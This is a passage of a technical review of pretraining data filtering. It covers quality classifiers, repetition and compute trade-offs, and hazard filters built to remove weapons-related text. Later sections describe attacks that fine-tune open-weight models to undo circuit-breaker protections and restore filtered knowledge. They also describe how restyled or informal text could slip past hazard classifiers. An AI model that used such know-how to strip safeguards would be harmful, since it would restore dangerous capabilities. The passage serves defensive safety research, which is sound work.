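For DCLM, Li and colleagues compared rankings and checked whether filters that agreed more with people were more useful. They asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random web pages as good or bad for training a language model. Each page got three labels, and the majority decided its final label. Pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

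The team measured each filter's agreement with these labels by ROC-AUC, the chance that the filter ranks a random good page above a random bad one. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge each page, agreed most with the human labels, at about 82%. But a model trained on the pages it selected had a CORE score of only about 28.5, while several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters both had about 73% agreement, so agreement did not predict which one would produce the better model.

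Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform, though they did not test this. There are other possible explanations. The annotators' instructions were similar to AskLLM's prompt, which may have raised AskLLM's agreement with them. ROC-AUC also measures ranking across all pages, whereas these filters kept only about the top 15%, so a filter can score well overall and still choose poorly at the top. Still, the study shows that looking reasonable to educated readers is weak evidence that a quality filter works.

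### Better benchmark scores, worse predictions of the good text

Filters like DCLM's learn from a set of good examples. If they select web pages that resemble those examples, a model trained on the selected pages should become better at predicting the examples themselves. Saada, Béthune and colleagues tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first published in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

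They built filters from five sets of good examples, including OpenOrca (a collection of instructions and responses), KnowledgePile (web text chosen for its knowledge content) and the questions from ARC Easy. Each filter was a simple classifier on embeddings. They applied each one to RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, at varying levels of strictness, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the text it selected. Every selection was large enough to train on without repeating text.

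Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC Easy. But for every set of good examples except ARC Easy itself, the loss on those examples fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filtering produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

This happens because the score depends on the ratio between how common a text is among the good examples and how common it is on the web. The made-up figures below show the effect.

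| Kind of text | Share of good examples | Share of web pages | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Worked explanations | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Everything else | 0% | 68% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that keeps 32% of pages selects all the articles and explanations, and a model trained on them should predict the good examples well. A filter that keeps 2% selects only explanations, so a model trained on those pages gets worse at predicting ordinary articles, which make up 60% of the good examples. The model's score may still rise if the benchmark questions resemble the explanations.

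Saada and colleagues found this pattern in KnowledgePile, which they divided into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring tenth kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. The high-scoring parts were also closer to ARC Easy in embedding space. They also resampled web text to match OpenOrca as a whole. Models trained on this text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filter's selection did, but scored lower on benchmarks.

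The benchmark gains are real, but they come from matching one part of the good set as well as from removing noise. Which part depends on what is rare on the web, and it can be superficial. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team also chose shorter web pages as negative examples.

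Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality, under which text A is higher quality than text B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. This can happen because some text is easier to learn from. When they made bad text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed the test, but text selected by the OpenOrca classifier did not. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5% did.

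They conclude that the classifier's score reflects similarity in style or subject more than general quality. The test is biased toward variety, though, and they note that the middling pages may simply have been more varied. It also measures how well a model predicts web text, which is not what most developers want to improve.

### Topics and kinds of writing

Subject matter affects the scores too. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu by topic and compared the sizes of the groups. Education and teaching took up a much larger share of FineWeb-Edu, as did history, culture and politics. Business, finance and law took up a smaller share, and so did entertainment and travel.

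These preferences affect which kinds of text a trained model predicts well. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better than one trained on FineWeb, but the FineWeb model predicted general web text and posts from Reddit and Twitter better.

The classifiers' topic preferences also help explain the benchmark results. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mixture of topics for MMLU had much more science and technology, followed by history and health. FineWeb-Edu's filter has similar preferences. The best mixture for HellaSwag had more tutorials and more about hobbies, fashion and the home. This fits Hugging Face's finding that a stricter educational threshold raised scores on knowledge tests and lowered them on HellaSwag.

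The kind of writing in the training data affects a model's performance even without a quality filter. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with most models seeing only one kind of web text. Among these, the models trained on descriptions and on how-to guides had the best average scores. Opinion pieces and reviews came fourth, and news did surprisingly badly. A random mixture of all kinds beat any one kind alone, and some combinations of the better kinds improved results considerably.

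A quality filter can therefore reasonably respond to style, but an encyclopedic style is not the only useful one. Text in the same category as the tea review trained good models, even though FineWeb-Edu's student classifier scored the review near 0.

Developers can limit a quality classifier's effect on the mix of topics by ranking pages only against others on the same subject, so that a business page is compared with other business pages and not with school lessons. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports sorting pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics before applying quality scores. Within each topic, the developers dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. This keeps a topic from disappearing but doesn't correct any preference for one style within it.

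### Is a correlate of quality good enough?

A developer who only wants a better model can accept most of this, because a quality filter just has to improve the selected text on average. Selecting for a feature that tends to accompany quality can achieve that.

A filter that responds only to style can still raise the share of good pages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are good, and 60 of the good pages and 90 of the other 900 are in an encyclopedic style. A filter that selects for that style keeps 150 pages, of which 60 are good, so the share of good pages rises from 10% to 40%. It loses 40 good pages and keeps 90 mediocre ones, but the developer can replace the lost pages by filtering more of the web. The benchmark gains in earlier tests suggest that real filters do at least this well.

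The argument depends on style and quality remaining correlated. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could restyle pages to get them into training data. The correlation could also weaken by accident as language models write more of the web, because they can put any content into a tidy, informative style. Nvidia's machine-translated conversations and advertisements, which received high scores, may be an early example. A developer can check for this by regularly training new test models on the filtered text.

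### When the target is hazardous text

The same argument fails for a hazard filter. Suppose a classifier responds only to technical style and has the same error rates as the filter above, so it removes 60% of the dangerous documents and 10% of the harmless ones. The other 40% of the dangerous documents go into training, and collecting more web pages would only add more dangerous documents that the filter misses.

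A filter that relied on style would miss dangerous documents written in an unusual style for their subject, such as informal discussions or loose summaries. Even if it removed every formal version of a piece of information, the model may still be able to learn it from an informal one. The filter would also wrongly remove harmless documents, mostly from fields that share the technical style, so the model could lose much of what it would have learned about those fields.

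The results of Saada and colleagues suggest that using random web pages as negative examples would worsen a hazard classifier's misses. Of the documents its developer had labeled dangerous, a classifier built like theirs would give the lowest scores to those that most resemble ordinary web text, so a high threshold for removal would leave them in the training data.

It is unclear how strongly style affects a real hazard filter. The restyling experiment used classifiers for educational value, and their teachers' instructions mention writing style. A teacher prompted to judge only whether a document conveys dangerous information might score more consistently across styles, and a student trained on those scores might be somewhat more consistent too. But the student would still learn from whatever features separate the two classes in its training sample, and style may be the easiest of these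 to use.

A held-out test may not reveal that a classifier relies on style or a field's vocabulary. If 95% of the dangerous documents in a test set are technical in style and 95% of the harmless ones are not, a classifier that responds only to style will score 95% accuracy. But it will misclassify every harmless document written in a technical style and every dangerous one that isn't.

*Style or Content?* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which classifiers meant to recognize style can use content as a shortcut. This goes unnoticed when style and content are linked in the same way in the training and test data. The study controls the strength of that link by using parallel texts, which express the same content in different styles.

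A developer could test a hazard filter similarly by rewriting known dangerous and harmless documents in several styles. Recall should stay about the same across versions of the dangerous documents, and the false-positive rate should stay about the same across versions of the harmless ones. Someone would have to check that each rewrite kept the content, since even the simple instructions in the Wikipedia experiment did not always prevent changes. Human judgments should be more useful here than they were for DCLM, because a specialist can tell whether a passage still conveys the dangerous information, but nobody can tell from reading a page how much it will improve a benchmark score.

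If the scores change with style, the developer can add the rewritten documents to the classifier's training data, with examples of both classes in every style. Both classes seem to be needed, because adjusting only the positive examples in the experiment on length did not remove the bias.

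## Does quality filtering still help when compute grows?

A strict filter gives a developer better text but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat what the filter keeps. A run as long as Llama 3's would go through FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens more than eleven times. The developer could instead loosen the filter to add worse but unseen text, or look for more good text, as Su and colleagues did with their ensemble.

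Concern that strict filters can backfire predates these corpora. In 2021, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported that aggressively filtering Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. It suggested a different cause, which is that selecting very strongly for an imperfect measure of quality may eventually harm quality itself.

### What is repeated text worth?

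Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure how much a model gains from repeated text. They trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters for the same length of time, one with a single pass over 178 billion different tokens and the other with four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Benchmark scores also didn't differ significantly for up to about four passes.

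To describe what happens with more passes, the team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

*D*′ = *U* + *U R*\* (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table gives values calculated from the formula.

| Passes over the same text | Worth this many passes' length of fresh text |
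|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |

The second column can never exceed 16, however long training goes on. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, DCLM's 1 trillion unique tokens would be worth about 10 trillion fresh ones, and FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion would be worth only about 3 trillion. These figures are rough because the formula assumes every document repeats equally often.

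Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps enough to justify repeating the remaining text. A perplexity filter that kept the best 25% of their text improved benchmark scores, even though the model had to train on the selected text almost twice. Removing duplicates, which left enough text for only a quarter of the run, did not help. They recommend filtering mainly for noisy datasets. Their main source was C4, which heuristic filters had already cleaned, so further filtering had less room to improve it than it would a raw crawl.

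### Matching the filter to the compute

The formula treats all text as equally good, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop repeating good pages and start adding mediocre ones. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied that choice in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, for models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps about 10% of them. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. The advantage shrank as training continued, and after about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times.

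The best threshold for another filter also loosened as compute grew. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best at 32 million samples, and keeping the top 40% worked best at 640 million. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer can't choose a filter without knowing how much compute the training run will use. The exact crossing point may not apply to language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing pairs with one another and their developers routinely make 30 or 40 passes over the data.

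*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on language models, comparing the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb with DCLM's corpus, the top 10% of RefinedWeb as ranked by DCLM's fastText filter. Ten passes over the DCLM text gave better benchmark results than one pass over RefinedWeb, but only with a higher weight decay, which limits how closely a model fits repeated text. The table shows CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total.

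| Passes over DCLM text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten passes. A developer who kept the usual setting could have blamed the filter for a loss that came mostly from the training recipe. Fang and colleagues also found that repeating good text does no less harm than repeating poor text, though good text starts from a higher level of performance. They expect this advantage to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, so that a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat a great many over DCLM.

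Developers can repeat some pages more often than others. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.7 trillion tokens by the average of two quality classifiers' scores and varied how much training text came from each quality level. In two runs with 850-million-parameter models, the top 5% of text appeared about 16 times in one mixture and about 10 times in the other. The models did equally well at first, but the one with more repetition ended with higher loss.

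The team then fitted a formula that assigns each quality level an amount of information per token and lowers that amount as the text repeats. Its predictions for models of up to 7 billion parameters were off by 0.15% on average. For a model of 2.5 billion parameters, its best mixture took 50% of the tokens from the top 5% of pages, 49% from the next 15%, and 1% from the 20% after that, which meant about ten passes over the best pages and three over the next group. The model trained on this mixture beat four others trained on different mixtures, so a fairly strict selection was still the best choice at this size, even with the repetition.

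### When no filter is the best filter

A scaling study from May 2026 examined the case Fang and colleagues had warned about, in which a developer has plenty of compute but little text. The researchers made five filtered versions of a pool of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text. The strictest filter, DCLM's full pipeline, kept about 2%, or roughly 13 million tokens. They trained models of 15 million parameters and up on the different versions, repeating the text as often as necessary and tuning the weight decay.

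Filtering helped the smallest models, but from 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered pool gave the lowest loss once training had gone on long enough. The filter had kept only 13 million tokens, which may be too few for any model to learn much from, whatever their quality. A second test therefore used 100 million tokens of DCLM text instead, and large enough models still did better on the unfiltered pool.

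With larger pools, it took more training for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. The researchers measured this for a model with 1 billion parameters, using RefinedWeb's rules as the filter.

| Tokens in the pool | Passes needed | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | about 100 billion |

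The pool grew 15-fold from the first row to the last, but the training needed to reach the crossing point grew about 150-fold. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach it. An 80-million-parameter model never reached it on the largest pool.

The researchers extended these results to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. Both assumptions gave a crossing point near 10<sup>30</sup> operations. The researchers put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030.

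The two estimates describe very different models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. At 10<sup>30</sup> operations, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool about 40 times, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the forecast's, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing on that pool at only about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

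The forecast also assumes ordinary pretraining of dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. It leaves out later training stages and changes to the data mixture during training. Developers also add synthetic text, which could postpone the crossing point by giving them more good tokens. The web now contains more machine-written text than the pool does, since the pool dates from before 2023.

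Another limitation is that the main results measure loss rather than performance on tasks. Loss favors a model trained on raw web pages when the test text includes such pages. The researchers also checked three benchmarks, PIQA, ARC Easy and Social IQA, and found roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. None of these benchmarks measures advanced knowledge.

Filtering loses its value only when a developer has enough compute to train on the whole pool, probably many times. For now, most developers are far from that point. Someone training on 15 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion has to leave out about 94% of it anyway, so it makes sense to leave out the worst text.

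### Random strings and shuffled words

To find out how bad text could get before it did harm, the researchers added junk to the 670-million-token pool, either random strings or documents with their words shuffled. The junk hurt small models, but large models that trained for long enough tolerated it. Shuffled text even helped a model with 330 million parameters, which had a lower loss on normal web text after training on the pool plus twice as much shuffled text than after training on the pool alone.

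A large model can tolerate junk because it can usually recognize it. The first few words show whether a document is in normal order, and a model with enough capacity can learn separate habits for ordered and shuffled text. There is no such clue for the first token of a document, and there the advantage of the shuffled text disappeared. The paper also proves a version of this for a simple linear model with limited capacity. The different kinds of data interfere with one another when that capacity is too small, but a large enough model learns each kind as well as possible.

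The gain from shuffled text probably has two sources. A shuffled page about volcanoes still shows that "lava", "ash" and "eruption" belong together, and a model can only predict its words by working out the subject, a skill that also helps with normal pages. The extra text may also act as a regularizer, keeping the model from memorizing a small pool of text it sees many times. The study doesn't establish how much each contributes.

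In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training data and also found that moderate corruption did limited damage. The effective amount of data fell more slowly than its quality.

False statements should do more harm than gibberish, because they look like normal text. The 2026 study describes this with a simple model that answers a question according to the share of relevant documents supporting each answer. If a share *p* supports the right answer, filtering lowers the loss on that question by

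−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) *r*)

where *r* is the share of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right documents that it keeps. With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the loss falls by 0.29. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini judge web pages related to MMLU astronomy questions, it found an average of 2.03 that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. That makes *p* about 0.94, and the same filter would lower the loss by only 0.03. A filter that removed right documents more often than wrong ones would raise it.

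### Consequences for hazard filters

These results are about learning efficiently from limited text, while a hazard filter is meant to prevent learning. If a large model improves even when trained on poor text, it presumably learns something from dangerous text too, which is why a developer would remove that text. The finding that it may be best to use no quality filter is therefore not a reason to drop a hazard filter.

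Dropping quality filtering would make hazard filtering harder. DCLM's pipeline keeps 1.6% of its raw pool, and the text it discards probably includes many messy pages on dangerous subjects. Without that pipeline, the hazard filter would have to score about 60 times as much text, much of it unlike the clean documents that developers usually train classifiers on.

The junk experiments also suggest that large models may learn from the remnants of hazardous text that a filter leaves behind, such as garbled copies, fragments and passing mentions. This is an inference, because the researchers did not filter out any subject. A lower loss from training on shuffled words also doesn't show that a model can recover a fact or a procedure from them, since shuffling would destroy information such as the order of the steps.

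*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many facts models of different sizes remembered. With the biographies at a fixed share of the corpus, models below a certain size remembered almost nothing, while those above it remembered most of the facts. This threshold was higher when the biographies made up a smaller share. A filter that leaves too little text for a small model to learn from might therefore leave enough for a larger one.

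The same experiments show that text that a filter misses can also be harmless. With biographies making up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it uses where it reduces the loss most, favoring common patterns over rare facts. They also found that models memorized more when the training text included fewer biographies and repeated each one more often. For a hazard filter, this suggests that missing many copies of one dangerous document could be worse than missing the same number of unrelated ones.

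A model might also reconstruct information that no single document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could infer a hidden fact from evidence spread across their training documents. In one task, a model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used that to answer further questions. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures. Inferring a city is also much easier than reconstructing a technical method.

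*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that, as compute grew, filtered models improved more slowly on the removed subject than unfiltered models did, which is evidence that more compute doesn't simply undo a filter.

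## What have hazard filters built this way achieved?

Two experiments published in August 2025 applied the method to weapons-related text. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford filtered out text about biological threats. Both groups then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. These models scored lower on tests of the hazardous subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and about the same on most other tests. Neither group measured how much hazardous text its filter missed in the real corpus.

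### Anthropic's classifiers

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing a classifier, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer MMLU and WMDP questions. For the harmful answers, they used a version of the model trained to help with any request, presumably because the standard version would often have refused.

They describe five methods. Two of these have two versions each, which makes seven classifiers.

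| Classifier | How it scores a document | Model it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned constitutional | Learns from text labeled harmful or harmless | A small language model |
| Prompted constitutional (two versions) | Checks the document against written rules, called a constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
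| fastText | Weighs words and pairs of words | None |
| Named entities | Measures how densely names from a list appear | None |

The holdout-loss classifier relies on a "canary" model that has either trained on harmful documents or has some in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text. The score is in effect

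loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary

which makes it a relative of CCNet's perplexity filter. Subtracting the canary's loss from the ordinary model's keeps the classifier from flagging text that any model would find easy.

The prompted constitutional classifier had the highest F1 on the test documents, 0.96, followed by the finetuned one with 0.94. The team left the name list out of this test because it is meant to catch only some kinds of harmful text. They chose the finetuned classifier because the prompted one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over a whole corpus.

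They then trained language models to compare three filters: the finetuned classifier alone, the same classifier plus the name list, which flagged more documents, and a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier. Adding the name list did not consistently help. The two-step filter failed, since models trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

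This is surprising, because the prompted classifier had done best on the test documents. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be easier to convey through labeled examples than through a written definition. DCLM's developers similarly found that AskLLM agreed best with human labels but selected worse training text than fastText did. The order of the steps may also matter. If the prompted classifier had to confirm each removal, it could only return documents to the training corpus, including any hazardous ones it wrongly cleared.

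The team also checked the filter's precision by reading samples of the flagged documents, and found that they contained the kind of information the team wanted to remove. To check recall, the team would have had to search for hazardous documents among those the filter kept.

### The fall from 33.7% to 30.8%

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

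The published reduction of 33% refers to accuracy above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was therefore 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Without subtracting chance, the reduction would be 2.9 / 33.7, or about 9%. Subtracting chance is reasonable because a model that knows nothing still answers a quarter of the questions correctly, but it magnifies small errors. If the margins are independent standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% reduction runs from about 22% to 44%.

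If the models guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, their scores mean that the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. By this estimate, the filter removed about a third of a small amount of knowledge. It might remove a larger or smaller share from a model that knew more.

At the chosen threshold, filtering caused no significant drop in any of the useful abilities the team tested. These were general knowledge (MMLU), chemistry and biology, mathematics, code and prose. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. For code and prose, the team used the score

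2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

so 1 means no change, and a 1% rise in perplexity gives 0.99. The chemistry and biology questions are the more demanding test, because those subjects are closest to the removed text and suffered most when the filter was too strict.

Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds, and choosing one after seeing the scores may have made the trade-off look slightly better than it is. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report what share of the corpus they removed, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment closely. They also leave open whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

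### The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* used a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, which tests knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The paper could therefore include more about its data and methods than it could have for dangerous text.

WMDP's developers had also sorted research papers into 24,453 that contain the target knowledge and 66,360 about general biology. The team used these labeled papers to build its filter:

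1. **Make a term list.** Llama-3.3-70B extracted specialized terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then judged whether each term was relevant on its own. The team discarded terms that were also common in general biology, keeping those for which target papers made up at least 40% of occurrences. This left 6,178 terms.
2. **Search every document.** Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus. About 92% of pretraining documents pass at this step.
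3. **Classify the rest.** ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier that can read 8,192 tokens at once, scores the flagged documents. It scores long documents in parts and removes the whole document if any part exceeds the threshold.

The classifier learned from 198,184 documents.

| Source of training documents | Target class | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Collections labeled by WMDP's developers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
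| Papers rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labeled by Llama-3.3-70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The team had a model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams because the same knowledge can appear on the web in many forms. This should make the classifier rely less on the style of research papers. However, target documents make up 71% of the rewritten examples but only 34% of the whole training set, so the classifier could learn to treat the rewriting model's style as a weak sign of hazardous content.

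For the web documents, the team followed FineWeb-Edu's method, except that the teacher labeled only documents the term list had flagged. Llama, which was told to include borderline cases, put about 8,500 of 75,000 documents (11%) in the target class, counting those held back for testing. The list flagged 8.4% of the pretraining corpus, so if these documents were typical of those flagged, about 1% of the corpus contained the target knowledge by Llama's standard, plus whatever the list missed.

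In a test on held-out documents, the term list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, but neither figure measures its performance on the web. The test included 1,027 target and 6,637 non-target web documents that the list had already flagged, so it was certain to flag them again. Most of the remaining target documents were papers from the collection used to make the list, or rewritten versions of those papers. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the list catches informal web text that covers the same knowledge in other words. The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training corpus itself because labeling enough documents would have been too difficult.

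### Which steps come from quality filtering?

Both groups kept the core of the quality-filtering recipe and added steps to deal with a target that is rare and costly to miss.

| Step | Anthropic | *Deep Ignorance* | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a small classifier in place of a large model | Yes | Yes | Quality filtering |
| Have a large model label web documents | Not described | Yes | Quality filtering |
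| Compare models trained on equal amounts of text | Yes | Yes | Quality filtering |
| Take target examples from outside the corpus | Model-written, for testing | Research papers | Quality filtering (DCLM) |
| Include harmless text from neighboring fields | In the test documents | In training and testing | Added |
| Narrow the search with a term list | No | Yes | Added |
| Score every part of a long document | Not described | Yes | Added |
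| Test for knowledge that should disappear | Yes | Yes | Added |

DCLM's developers chose curated examples, although a random sample of the web would have contained plenty of good pages. Developers of hazard filters have less choice, because a random sample would contain few hazardous documents. The term list helps with this scarcity by raising the share of target documents among those given to the teacher and the classifier.

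Anthropic instead used its name list to flag documents in addition to those the classifier found. This could raise recall but did not reduce the amount of text the classifier had to process.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of DCLM's corpus, so the text had already passed DCLM's quality filter. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, combined web text with research papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction data. The team included extra science to make the unfiltered model a demanding comparison.

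The two main filtered models depended more on the term list than the pipeline suggests. The "strong" filter removed every document the list flagged, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The team also trained a model using the classifier in both stages.

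WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868. It also used a "cloze" version, in which the model doesn't see the list of options and the researchers measure the probability it gives each answer separately, then compare them. Chance on this version is also 25%.

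| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong: term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, all three filters brought the model close to chance. On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed 42% of the accuracy above chance and the weak filter 50%. The remaining accuracy may reflect real knowledge or general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra training on about 99,000 exam-style documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by 2 points each.

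The differences between the three filters are too small to rank them with confidence, because each multiple-choice score is based on 868 questions and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The classifier's main benefit seems to be that it returns harmless documents to the corpus without restoring much of the target knowledge.

Anthropic's two-step filter had failed at this. One possible reason for the difference is the threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance*, which cleared a document only if the classifier gave it almost no chance of being in the target class. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, but the paper doesn't list scores for the model trained with it.

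The weak filter probably didn't improve general ability. Most of the apparent gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The weakly filtered model scored 54% there and the unfiltered model 47%, but the team reports 52% for the unfiltered model in another comparison. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for no filter, 58.3% for the strong filter and 59.2% for the weak one. Removing over 8% of documents therefore did little damage, and the team came to think that filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much.

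The benchmarks may not show everything the models lost. The team's random samples of documents that the weak filter had removed from the annealing data included medical papers on Crohn's disease and lung transplants, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a canceled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Losing many ordinary medical papers could make a model worse at medicine, yet its average score on four general benchmarks would barely change.

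The results look stronger than Anthropic's. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. These drops are 46% and 42% of the original margin above chance, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. But the two experiments used different models, corpora and subjects. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also don't mention removing questions that a model could guess from the options. If their models got some answers this way, a filter could not have removed that part of the score, and the loss of actual knowledge would be greater than 33%.

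Building the full filtering pipeline and running it over both phases took 0.83% of the computing operations needed to train one model. About half of those operations went into generating training documents for the classifier, so producing labeled examples took more computation than scoring the corpus, whereas scoring took more for FineWeb-Edu. Filtering used a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,900 H100 hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. The chips may have been idle for much of that time, since the term search runs on ordinary processors.

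### Can further training restore the knowledge?

Anyone can undo many of the safeguards of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, by training it further. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training its models on the target papers from WMDP for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The longest comparable attack it found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps.

All the models learned from the papers, but according to the *Deep Ignorance* summary, the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. The team compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing when the target subject comes up. A small amount of training on the papers removed that protection. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also removed it, but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous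 questions. Circuit breaking seems to block access to knowledge that remains in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from new text.

The team calls this resistance and does not claim that filtering would withstand unlimited training. Its attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and an attacker who could afford that could probably afford to continue. The team expects good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, noting that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. However, that sum also paid for the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so collecting similar papers might cost far less. Data on a real hazard could be harder to find than data on this stand-in topic.

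Training on false information did not strengthen the protection. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with deliberate errors and added the rewritten versions to the annealing data. Some models trained on this data scored higher on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents still familiarized them with the field's vocabulary.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

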